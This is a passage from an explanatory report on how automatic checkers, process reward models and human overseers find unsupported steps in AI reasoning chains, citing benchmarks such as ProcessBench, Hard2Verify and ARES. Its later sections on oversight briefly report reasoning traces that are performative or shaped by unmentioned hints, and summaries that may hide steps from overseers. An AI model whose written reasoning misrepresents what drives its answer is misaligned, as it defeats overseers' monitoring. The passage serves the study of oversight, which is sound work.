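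ProcessBench measures a checker's accuracy on faulty solutions, $a$, and on correct solutions, $b$, and scores the checker by their harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$. A checker that never finds a fault therefore scores zero. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9.

These solutions are probably easier to judge than average, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30 per cent of the total. Three experts first judged each solution, and up to two more joined when they disagreed. On the hardest problems, the first three all agreed on only 48 per cent of the faulty solutions.

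Hard2Verify, a harder successor, contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which require a proof or other open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong. A step that uses a result gets no credit unless the solution has stated the result correctly and justified its use.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same solutions with a more elaborate prompt. The table gives the harmonic mean of each judge's accuracy on right steps and its accuracy on wrong steps. The last column gives the corresponding score for finding the first error.

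| Judge | Every step, original prompt | Every step, newer prompt | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | – | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 83.9 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | – | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 69.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | – | 39.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 71.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 73.7 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 69.3 (best of three runs) | 60.6 |

With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5. The two Gemini results come from different prompts, so the newer version's lower score may not mean that it is a worse judge. Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it inherits an earlier error, but the newer prompt asks for specific defects and the steps they occur in, so a judge may leave out the steps that only inherit one. gpt-oss-120b also scored lower with the newer prompt, which fits this explanation. These results don't include GPT-6.2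 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Weak judges fail mostly by approving wrong steps. GPT-4.1 scored 24.7 when judging every step, and its two published averages imply that it accepted about 98 per cent of the right steps but caught only 14 per cent of the wrong ones.

Several judges working independently find more defects than one. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b list defects separately and then debate them, which raised the score to 82.3. Checking all 200 solutions this way cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the benefit came from pooling the lists, since flagging every step that any judge had flagged worked nearly as well as a debate. A majority vote did much worse because judges who find the same flaw often attach it to different steps.

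A model may also be worse at checking its own reasoning than another model's. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 36 per cent lower on its own chains than on those of other reasoning models. This would be expected if the checker shares the misconception that produced the error.

The DeltaBench test set has 1,236 long chains by early reasoning models, covering maths, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains average 4,418 tokens, and people marked errors by section rather than by step. GPT-4 Turbo had the best score in early 2025, 40.8 per cent. By the same measure, Wang and colleagues obtained 43.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47.9 per cent for the three-copy jury. So judges have made little progress on long, messy chains, even though they now do well on neatly written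 proofs.

### Models trained to score steps

A process reward model is a language model retrained to output a score for each step. Developers use these scores to reward good steps during training or to choose among several solutions. Lightman and colleagues made the approach prominent in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step* and its dataset PRM800K, which contains human judgments of individual steps in model-written maths solutions. Zheng and colleagues trained their own version on PRM800K. They took a 7-billion-parameter maths model and replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that classifies the step just finished as right or wrong.

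Human verdicts are expensive, so other developers estimate them. Math-Shepherd had a model continue from each step many times and labelled the step by how often the continuations reached the right answer. But this measures whether a model can still reach the right answer after the step, not whether the step is valid. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, strong models nearly always recovered from an inserted false statement, so this method would have given many of those statements good labels. On ProcessBench, Math-Shepherd scored 31.5 and the model trained on PRM800K scored 56.5.

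Training a checker on final answers alone takes even less work. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a method that assumes a solution reaches the right answer only if all its steps are correct, and compares many solutions to infer which steps caused the failures. Solutions that reach the right answer through a bad step break this assumption. In ProcessBench, the experts found errors in 3.5 per cent of right-answer solutions to the easiest problems and 51.8 per cent of those to the hardest. *The Weakest Link* reports that performance tended to fall when more of these mislabelled solutions were deliberately added to the training data.

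*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains the scorer without step labels, using a language model's own ability to judge. But large collections of step labels still seem to give the best results. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new method beat an ordinary process reward model trained on the same data by 9.2 per cent on ProcessBench, but the older Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, trained on far more step labels, had the best overall score.

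High scores on familiar problems don't carry over to hard ones. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding the first error in Hard2Verify. Much of the difference is probably because most process reward models produce only a score, while a general model can write out its own reasoning before it judges a step.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) breaks errors down more finely, using GPT-4o to rewrite correct PRM800K solutions so that they contain particular faults. The dataset has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels in nine categories, including redundancy, circular reasoning and contradiction. The best model in early 2025 scored 68.8, against 83.8 for people. One category covers missing conditions or assumptions that the reasoning needs, and closely resembles the example of the bridge that nobody said was steel. People scored 81.6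 on this category, DeepSeek-R1 63.3 and the large Qwen process reward model 60.3.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Mukherjee and colleagues also planted errors in correct solutions and rewrote the later steps to match. With their method, described next, GPT-4o correctly labelled 87 per cent of the steps in those solutions, compared with 65 per cent in solutions with natural errors.

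### Checking a step against its own premises

If earlier errors mislead a judge, one remedy is to show it only the statements a step relies on. Mukherjee and colleagues first ask a language model which earlier statements a step uses. They define the step's premises as a minimal set of statements sufficient to verify it. Two more prompts check the step's calculations in isolation and whether the step is consistent with its premises alone. Finally, a program follows the links through the chain and marks a step as a propagated error if it passes both checks but depends on a step that failed.

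In the bridge chain, the conclusion about corrosion would link to the sentence about steel bridges. Once the checker rejects that sentence, the program marks the conclusion as well. The overdue figure links only to the two dates and the regulation, so it is not marked.

This raised GPT-4o's accuracy in labelling propagated errors on the school maths problems from 13 to 45 per cent. Its accuracy on original mistakes rose from 48 to 55 per cent, while its accuracy on correct steps fell from 96 to 94 per cent. Smaller models lost more accuracy on correct steps. When Llama 3.1 8B judged entirely correct solutions, the share of steps it labelled correctly fell from 92 to 65 per cent. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview, and the researchers found problems with 5 of the 71 error labels they checked by hand.

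The method depends on finding every premise of a step, since missing one can make a good step look unsupported. The strongest models tested usually found about 90 per cent or more of the premises. Asking about all the earlier steps together worked better than asking about each pair of steps in turn, and it takes far fewer queries in a long chain. But the method can only link a step to premises stated in the question or the chain. "This bridge is steel" is stated in neither, so the checker has to notice that the other premises are not enough to support the step.

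A checker that follows links also spreads its own mistakes. *ReasonDiag*, the system presented in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), once rejected the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. For example, $4 + 5 + 6$ is the sixth triangular number, 21, minus the third, 6. The system had looked up a related but different claim and treated it as a refutation. It then flagged 18 steps in a row.

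The step where an error becomes visible may not be the step that caused it, so *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) separates detecting a suspicious step from tracing the source of the error. For example, if line two of the bridge chain contains the assumption that the bridge is steel, and line ten correctly quotes a document describing a stone arch, the contradiction appears in line ten even though the mistake is in line two.

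### ARES: premises that count only some of the time

Accepting or rejecting each premise outright is awkward when a step is only doubtful. You et al. address this with ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), which uses an entailment checker $\mathcal{E}(P, H)$. The checker takes a set of premises $P$ and a claim $H$ and returns a number from 0 to 1. In their experiments, a language model chooses one of seven labels. "Very likely" becomes 1, "likely" 0.8, "somewhat likely" 0.6, "neutral" 0.5, and so on down to 0.

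ARES goes through the chain many times. On each run, it starts with the base claims and uses the checker to score how strongly they support the first derived claim. If the score is 0.8, ARES keeps that claim as a premise with probability 0.8 and otherwise drops it. It then scores the second derived claim against the premises it has kept, and continues this way to the end of the chain. A claim's final score is its average score over all runs.

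For the bridge, suppose the checker gives "fifteen months overdue" a score of 1. It gives the generalisation about steel bridges 0.2, because nothing in the base claims is about steel or corrosion. It gives the conclusion 0.6 when the generalisation is among the premises and 0.2 when it isn't. In 300 runs, ARES keeps the generalisation about 60 times, so the conclusion's average is

$$\frac{60 \times 0.6 + 240 \times 0.2}{300} = 0.28.$$

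| Step | Score with all earlier steps as premises | ARES score |
|---|---|---|
| It is fifteen months overdue | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overdue steel bridges usually corrode | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| So this one is probably corroded | 0.6 | 0.28 |

If scores below 0.5 count as unsupported, both methods flag the generalisation, but only ARES also flags the conclusion.

To write this in general, let $\alpha_i$ be 1 if a run keeps claim $i$ and 0 if it drops it. The base claims can be uncertain too, each with a probability $p_i$ of being kept. To get the probability of a particular selection of base claims, one multiplies together $p_i$ for every claim kept and $1-p_i$ for every claim dropped:

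$$\prod_{\text{kept}} p_i \times \prod_{\text{dropped}} (1-p_i)$$

In the paper, this is a single product in which both $p_i$ and $1-p_i$ have the exponent $\alpha_i$. The second exponent must be a misprint for $1-\alpha_i$. As printed, the formula would assign a single claim with $p = 0.95$ a probability of 0.0475 of being kept and a probability of 1 of being dropped.

The exact score of the $k$th derived claim is the checker's verdict averaged over every possible selection of earlier claims:

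$$\tau_k = \sum_{\alpha} \mathcal{E}(C(\alpha), C_{n+k})\,\Pr[\alpha]$$

Here $C(\alpha)$ is the set of claims kept. With three base claims, the tenth derived claim comes after 12 others, which gives $2^{12}$, or 4,096, possible selections, so ARES samples them.

The bridge calculation set every $p_i$ to 1, but You and colleagues used 0.95 in their main experiments, which can lower the score of a valid deduction. The overdue figure needs all three base claims, and a run keeps all three only 86 per cent of the time, so this step would score about 0.86 even though it is valid. In a separate comparison on the artificial chains, setting $p_i$ to 1 consistently worked best with a checker that gives graded scores.

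### What the sample bound guarantees

The number of runs follows from two standard inequalities. For one step, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of $N$ scores misses the exact value by $\varepsilon$ or more to at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. For $m$ steps, the chance that at least one estimate misses is no more than the sum of these chances, $2me^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Requiring that sum to be at most $\delta$ gives

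$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 10 steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, this is $\ln(400)/0.02$, or 300 runs, which require 3,000 entailment judgements. You and colleagues used 90 per cent confidence, which requires 265 runs. The number of runs grows slowly with chain length because $m$ appears inside a logarithm. A chain of 1,000 steps would need 530 runs at 95 per cent confidence, though each run would involve 1,000 judgements.

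Many of these judgements repeat, so a program can store and reuse the answers. In the bridge example, 300 runs nominally take 900 judgements, but only four of these are different, since only the third step is ever judged against two different sets of premises. In the experiments, the share of judgements needed ranged from 3 per cent on short artificial chains to 31 per cent on DeltaBench. Loosening the tolerance to 0.4 reduces the number of runs needed for a 10-step chain to 17. This hardly affected the results on artificial chains but lowered the PRMBench score from 64.0 to 59.5.

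The guarantee covers only sampling error. The estimates are likely to be close to what the same checker would give if ARES ran forever, but the checker can still be wrong. A language model probably learned in training that neglected steel rusts. If that leads it to score the generalisation at 0.8 instead of 0.2, the conclusion gets $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.52$ and passes. Three hundred runs would very likely give an estimate within 0.1 of 0.52, even though the user never said that the bridge was steel.

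You et al. acknowledge this dependence on the checker. They also assume that someone has already divided the text into single claims. In the bridge example, the conclusion contains an unstated claim about the bridge's material, and ARES can't score that claim separately unless another program first writes it out.

### How well ARES works

Averaged over four test sets, ARES with GPT-4o-mini as its checker reached a macro-F1 of 72.1 per cent. (Macro-F1 here averages the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps.) The average hides large differences:

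| Test set | ARES | One judgement of the whole chain | Each step against all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 64.0 | 64.3 | 59.6 |
| DeltaBench | 70.8 | 38.1 | 69.9 |
| ClaimTrees | 90.3 | 62.8 | 49.1 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 63.3 | 53.0 | 42.8 |

The last two sets were made by You and colleagues to contain propagated errors. ClaimTrees consists of chains like the one about AZ and SG, with one rule removed and everything that depends on it counted as unsound. CaptainCookRecipes does the same with recipes, removing an ingredient instead of a rule. ARES stayed at 89 per cent or above on ClaimTrees chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30 and 40 per cent.

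ARES has no clear advantage over the best simpler method on the two datasets that other researchers built. Judging the whole chain at once did as well on PRMBench, and judging each step against everything before it came within a point of ARES on DeltaBench. The step-by-step method does not hide earlier errors, so its large lead over the whole-chain judge there must come from examining one step at a time.

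With the small model Qwen3-4B as the checker, ARES averaged 59 per cent. It scored 63.6 on PRMBench, below a plain judge's 67.5, and 49.8 on DeltaBench, below the 57.9 of a method that compares each step with the base claims alone. You et al. found that Qwen3-4B often approved whatever claim came next. ARES can't correct for a checker that approves nearly everything, because ARES then keeps nearly every bad premise.

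They suggest that errors propagate less in natural chains and that annotators don't always mark the propagated ones. If so, the labels in those sets barely measure what ARES does best, which is detecting propagated errors. A stronger judge may also need less help. GPT-5.4 reads the entire solution and still scores about 84 on Hard2Verify, which counts steps built on an error as wrong. You et al. tested only two small language models and one process reward model, so it is unclear how much ARES would add to a leading model.

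### Law, medicine and open-ended research

Most of these tests use mathematics because people can settle whether a step is right. The problems have known answers and published solutions, and the text usually contains all the relevant premises. Even so, ProcessBench's doctoral-level annotators hesitated over olympiad problems until Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. A doctor or lawyer labelling steps would also have to decide what counts as common professional knowledge and how probable a conclusion must be to count as supported. Two competent annotators could therefore agree on every fact in a case and still mark different steps as unsupported.

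Some work has begun in medicine, law and science. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* uses the same task, finding the first error, for medical reasoning as for arithmetic and mathematics. VeriCoT has a pass rate on tax law questions, but that rate doesn't measure how accurately it locates bad steps. In the physics, chemistry and biology part of DeltaBench, 17 per cent of the errors were errors of knowledge. To find those, a checker needs a reliable reference as well as the chain of reasoning.

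A narrower task is to check whether a step quotes its source correctly. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to spot steps that misreport a supplied table, some of them from questions about finance. Training raised its F1 score from 69.5 to 78.2 per cent. A version trained on planted errors got worse at financial questions, another sign that such errors are a poor substitute for natural ones.

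Steps that use tools are harder to judge than steps written in ordinary text. On the science problems in *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini did nearly as well as the paper's specialised checker on ordinary steps but much worse on steps that called a tool.

Errors are also harder to find in longer runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the step at which an AI agent's work had gone wrong. The highest accuracy was 63.2 per cent on short runs of scientific data analysis and 26.8 per cent on long software projects. GPT-5.5 missed by an average of 1.5 steps in the science runs and 6.9 in the software runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that on the longest quarter of runs, accuracy at finding the first error dropped by 11 to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on individual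 steps dropped by 4 to 13.

In open-ended research, a checker's high score can be misleading. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) examined 116 runs in which AI systems doing scientific work made at least one error. In 68.1 per cent of them, the first error came at the first tool call. The paper attributes this partly to the test's setup, since the first substantive action is usually a tool call. A program could therefore score 68.1 per cent by always blaming the first tool call, without checking any of the reasoning. A checker that scored 65 per cent on these runs would do worse than that program.

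## Which steps should an overseer check, and against what?

A reasoning model can write 200 steps in less time than a person needs to check one against a document. Most of these steps repeat the question, do arithmetic or state what the model will try next, and only a few bring in a claim from outside. An overseer with an hour has to choose which steps to check. An automatic checker can help by flagging suspicious steps, but only if a reasonable proportion of its flags are right.

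### Why so many flags are false alarms

Suppose 4 of the 200 steps are unsupported, and a checker catches 90 per cent of unsupported steps but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. On average it flags 3.6 of the 4 unsupported steps and 19.6 of the 196 sound ones, so only about 16 per cent of its flags are right. Even a fairly good checker produces mostly false alarms here, because sound steps outnumber unsupported ones 49 to 1.

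Suppose somebody has already marked 30 steps as adding new content, and the 4 unsupported steps are among them. If the checker checks only those 30, it produces about 6 flags, of which 58 per cent are correct. The overseer reads a quarter as many flags and finds as many unsupported steps.

| Steps checked | Unsupported steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
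| All 200 | 3.6 | 19.6 | 16% |
| 30 marked steps, including all 4 unsupported | 3.6 | 2.6 | 58% |
| 30 marked steps, including only 3 of the 4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 50% |
| 30 marked steps, including all 4, with 30% false alarms | 3.6 | 7.8 | 32% |

Checking only the 30 marked steps is enough only if the marking missed nothing. An unsupported step outside the 30 will never be flagged, and the overseer can't tell this from the flags, since half of them are still right. Miscopied numbers are likely to be missed in this way, because a step that misquotes the user's date looks like a restatement rather than new content. Quotations and arithmetic are easy to check automatically, so an overseer should check them throughout the chain.

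The calculation also assumes that the checker is as reliable on the marked steps as on the others. It may well be less reliable on them, because distinguishing a true fact recalled from memory from an invented one is harder than spotting bad arithmetic. If the checker wrongly flags 30 per cent of the sound marked steps, only about a third of its flags are correct. Marking the steps also takes work, whether a person or a model does it.

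*When the Chain Breaks* (March 2026) presents ReasonDiag, an interactive tool that similarly narrows the search by skipping sentences that make no checkable claim. In a test on 13 long chains, 1,171 of the 2,030 sentences were checkable. The tool caught 80.1 per cent of the errors in an average chain, and 30.6 per cent of its flags were correct. When GPT-5 gave a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence, it caught 65.8 per cent of the errors, and 43.2 per cent of its flags were correct. The tool's designers preferred to catch more errors because a person can dismiss a false alarm but has to search the whole chain for an unflagged error.

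### The audit in order

An overseer can work through a chain in six stages. Applied to the chain about the bridge, they give these results:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Split the chain into claims | The inspection is fifteen months overdue; overdue steel bridges usually corrode; this bridge is probably corroded |
| Mark each claim as given, derived, recalled or assumed | The overdue figure and the verdict on this bridge are derived; the generalisation is recalled or assumed |
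| Write out unstated premises | This bridge is steel; nobody has repainted it since 2019 |
| Test recalled claims against sources | Look for a survey of steel bridges with late inspections |
| Decide whether the assumptions are acceptable | Ask the user about the material, or state it as a condition |
| Recheck whatever depends on a claim that failed | If the bridge is stone, the verdict on corrosion loses its support and the overdue figure stands |

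ReasonDiag automates much of this sequence. It splits the chain into sentences, sorts them by role, links each claim to its premises, searches the web for evidence and passes inferences to a logic solver. It doesn't write out unstated premises or decide which assumptions are acceptable, so its scores don't measure how well the full audit works.

A sentence can contain both true and false claims. Loki, the fact-checking program inside ReasonDiag, therefore breaks each sentence into separate questions before it searches. The published scores are for the whole tool, so they don't measure how often the splitting goes wrong.

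ReasonDiag marks steps using eight roles from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), including planning, computation, self-checking and fact retrieval. Fact retrieval covers both recalling an outside fact and repeating a detail of the problem. An overseer needs to separate these, because the user's text can confirm a detail of the problem but not an outside fact. In the 20 maths chains studied in *Thought Anchors*, a fifth of the sentences were fact retrieval. At that rate, a chain of 200 steps would have about 40 fact-retrieval steps.

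A claim should count as given only after someone has found it in the supplied text. Pham and colleagues describe chains in which the model uses memorized knowledge instead of the supplied passage. If that knowledge happens to agree with the right answer, checking the result won't reveal the substitution.

The mark also has to stay with a claim when the chain repeats it. One participant in the ReasonDiag study followed a chain about which New York Yankee drew the most walks in 1977. A statistic first appeared in the chain with "I recall" and "but I'm not sure", then reappeared later as plain fact, with no new evidence.

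Entailment checkers, ARES and process reward models can test the derived steps. Before calling a step unsupported, the overseer should search all the available premises, because most of the human-written steps that failed Ansari and Liza's test failed only because they cited too few premises.

### Several premises can fill the same gap

Either of two premises would connect the late inspection to corrosion, and the choice between them determines what the overseer looks up. To check "This bridge is steel, and nobody has repainted it since 2019", the overseer would need the maintenance log and the design drawings. To check "Its iron bolts rust unless someone greases them every few years", the overseer would need the specification of the bolts.

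Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, tried to limit this freedom. Annotators had to identify a familiar pattern of argument, turn it into an if-then sentence, and add whatever was missing until the conclusion followed strictly. In one tweet, the writer tells a politician who mandated a "useless vaccine" to go to jail. The pattern is an argument from moral judgement, and the missing premise is that such a mandate is wrong. Because the conclusion must follow strictly, no step stays hidden. Requiring a recognised pattern also prevents annotators from trivially repairing the argument by adding "if the premises, then the conclusion".

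Even with these rules, the annotators' agreement was only 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pastor and Oostdijk found in their later study that the five annotators were divided on 37 per cent of the tweets, and that one went against the majority up to twelve times as often as another. Some of this disagreement was inconsistency, but some came from readings that the text equally allows, so more careful annotators would not remove all of it.

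Filling a gap in another person's argument risks attributing to them something they never meant. This matters less in an audit of whether a model's conclusion has support, because any set of premises that supports the conclusion and that the overseer can confirm is enough, even if the model relied on something else. Refuting one candidate premise doesn't refute the conclusion, because a different premise may still fill the gap.

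Rival premises can support or contradict the same claim. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* gives the example of a torn spiderweb and the claim that a large insect recently escaped. The premise that webs tear when trapped prey escapes supports the claim, the premise that a small insect fled contradicts it, and the premise that wind tears webs leaves it undecided.

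In a follow-up, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) told DeepSeek v3.2 whether a claim was supposed to follow or be contradicted, and asked for premises that would make the connection. This is useful for reconstructing an argument whose structure is known. In an audit, asking only for premises that make the step work would be a mistake, because the model will usually find some. It is safer to ask for premises for and against the step, along with the record that would settle each one.

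A solver used to test the repaired argument may confirm claims that don't follow from their premises. In the spiderweb paper, the solver confirmed 49.6 per cent of the claims in one collection of short stories with no added premise, and 71.6 per cent when the model had supplied three linking premises. On a collection of arguments from online debates, the figures were 27.6 and 56.0 per cent. A typical item in the story collection goes from "Jane was a professor teaching piano to students" to Jane's spending the morning with coffee and a book, which doesn't follow. The system treats phrases with similar meanings as identical, which probably lets many gaps through.

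### Checking a claim against a source

*When the Chain Breaks* gives the example of a chain of reasoning that calculates how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The chain uses 1992 as the launch year, but Hubble was launched in 1990. A logic checker accepts the subtraction because it follows from the premises, so an overseer can catch the error only by checking the launch year against an outside source.

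Loki searches the web for each factual claim and sorts what it finds into supporting, refuting and irrelevant evidence. ReasonDiag flags a claim as an error if the sources conflict or there are none. This rule catches more errors, but it treats a claim that nobody has written about like one that the evidence contradicts. An overseer should reject a contradicted claim but may keep an undocumented one as an assumption. Some participants asked the tool's designers to separate missing evidence from contradicting evidence.

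If the chain cites a source, the overseer has to check that the source exists and that it supports the claim. Suppose the chain contains the claim that the bridge is steel and cites the 2019 inspection report. The report exists, but the word "steel" appears only in a sentence about the handrail. A program that only checks whether the report exists would accept the citation, and a keyword search might too.

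The proper test is whether the claim follows from the cited passage alone. Here it doesn't, so the overseer should treat the claim as recalled, though it may still be true. VeriCoT also took poorly supported premises from biomedical documents, so the problem isn't rare. A checker can also make the opposite mistake, as ReasonDiag did when it treated a page about a different theorem as a refutation of a true statement.

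An automatic judge may miss errors even when it has the right answer to compare against. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models some code, another model's analysis of whether the code had a security flaw, and the reference answer. By majority vote, the three judges labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

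According to one of those analyses, a program that reserves memory for two copies of a text would reserve too little if the text contained hidden null characters, which mark where a text ends. But the functions that copy the text stop at the same character as the function that measures it, so the copies fit. All three judges accepted the analysis anyway. When told to quote code for every condition a flaw requires, the judges accepted almost nothing as fully correct. Two human experts with the same materials agreed with each other moderately, and much more than the judges agreed with either of them.

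### Assumptions and what rests on them

The available documents won't settle every claim. Whether to accept an unsettled claim depends on how the answer will be used. Someone choosing which bridge to inspect next can assume that an unnamed bridge is steel, but someone deciding whether to close it to traffic shouldn't. A general rating of common-sense premises, like the one in *VeriCoT*, can't account for what a particular user will do with the answer. The overseer can also keep the assumption and state it as a condition of the answer.

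When a claim fails, the overseer has to find everything that relied on it. ReasonDiag outlines in red each step that depends on a flagged one. A mathematics student in the study followed the links back from the outlined final answer of a long subtraction problem. She found a step where the chain borrowed from the thousands digit but never reduced it.

The same links spread false alarms, and 44 per cent of the tool's wrong flags came from an earlier wrong flag. An overseer can therefore save work by checking the earliest flag in a run first, since dismissing it may clear the rest. If the earliest flag is right, the later steps may still be true, and the overseer needs to test each one again without the failed premise. The tool doesn't do this retesting, and some participants complained that it marks errors without resolving them.

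### Finding the sentences that sway the answer

An overseer can also rank steps by how much they affect the answer. Deleting a sentence is a poor test of this, because later sentences may repeat its content. Bogdan and colleagues instead have the model rewrite everything from that point on. For a sentence $S$, they collect 100 continuations of the chain with $S$ in place and 100 in which the model writes a new sentence, $T$, where $S$ would have been. They keep only the cases in which $T$ differs clearly in meaning from $S$, written $T \not\approx S$, and compare the final answers:

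$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $p(A)$ gives the probability of each answer with $S$ in place, and $p(A')$ gives it with the replacement. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model answers "corroded" in 80 per cent of continuations that include the generalisation about steel bridges and in 40 per cent of those that don't. The importance of that sentence is then

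$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 0.38.$$

One of the chains they studied works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model starts working towards an answer of 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the initial zero doesn't count. In the thirteenth sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reach 19 rises sharply. The calculations that follow matter less by this measure, because the model nearly always does them once it has made that decision.

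Across the 20 chains, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt influenced the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. The chains came from one 14-billion-parameter model working on ten hard maths problems, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. It apparently changes when a question's premises contradict the model's knowledge. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, a 2025 study of reasoning in counterfactual worlds, found that recalled facts and expressions of doubt had the most influence. Planning and computation had the most influence instead once a prompt had the model acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual. Recalled facts may therefore matter most where the user's documents contradict the model's knowledge.

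An overseer's time is best spent on claims that both lack support and affect the answer. A step such as "Let me convert this to decimal" may decide the answer, but it makes no factual claim that could need a source. An invented detail may have no effect on the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared cutting chains off at invented steps with cutting them off at similar ordinary steps. Cutting at the invented step more often left the answer as good or improved it, which suggests that many such steps come after the model's answer is already fixed.

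Logical dependence also matters when choosing which steps to check. A model likely to answer "corroded" from the start might give that answer whether or not it wrote that the bridge was steel, so resampling would rate that sentence as unimportant. Yet the conclusion would be unsupported without that sentence. An overseer should follow the links between premises when deciding whether to believe the conclusion, but needs the resampling result when trying to correct the model's behaviour.

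Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so 100 continuations from every sentence come to roughly 30 million tokens per chain. Resampling can miss content that returns in different words, so *Thought Branches* (2025) counts how many times a sentence must be resampled before its content stops returning, and measures the effect on the answer only after that. The same paper found that an unmentioned hint can act through small effects spread over the whole chain, in which case no single sentence will stand out.

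### What people notice when they check

Missing premises are the hardest fault for people to see. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to each read one chain of a model's reasoning about a moral situation and say whether it contained an error.

| Planted fault | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A crucial premise or step left out | 39.4% |
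| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Omissions were also the most common fault in chains that six models wrote without interference. Confident wording cut the odds that a reader reported an error by about two-fifths, and readers who agreed with the verdict tended to report fewer errors. These were quick judgements by paid online workers, so a trained auditor should do better. Still, a reader who writes out what each step needs can look for omissions without relying on noticing them by chance.

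Better presentation helps people check short chains of reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students each check ten solutions to school maths problems. One group read plain text, and the others used interactive versions that showed the steps as highlighted text, lines of code or a graph.

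| | Plain text | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step located | 66.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 seconds | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of every ten solutions had a planted error, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90 per cent on the first row, above every group's average. Locating the faulty step is a better test, and the graph's advantage on it is large. The difference in time was not statistically significant. The solutions had only four to seven steps, far fewer than in the chains that need an audit.

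For long chains, the evidence is mostly users' opinions. Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two chains, one of them 97 steps long, and rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study had no comparison group reading plain text, and it didn't report how many errors people found or how long they took. One participant said that working out the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning". *ReTrace* (2025) compared two visual displays with the raw text, but the questions were easy. People judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the text, which left almost no room for improvement, and 16 and 17 with the displays.

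### When the overseer sees only a summary

*When the Chain Breaks* reports that, as of March 2026, the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users a summary of the model's reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text. Summaries can leave out much of the reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that summaries for Claude models were about a fifth as long as the reasoning, and that one summary covered only the formatting of the answer.

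A summary that kept a random fifth of the 200 steps in the example above would have a 41 per cent chance of containing none of the 4 unsupported ones. Real summaries aren't random and probably favour steps that matter. But Li and colleagues argue, without testing it, that summarising may remove hedges, changes of mind and corrections, and may add unsupported claims. If so, an overseer who finds an unsupported claim in a summary can't tell whether the model or the summariser introduced it, and a premise that seems to be missing may be in the full chain.

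A summary can still persuade people. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 per cent with brief reasoning and 81.7 per cent with extensive reasoning.

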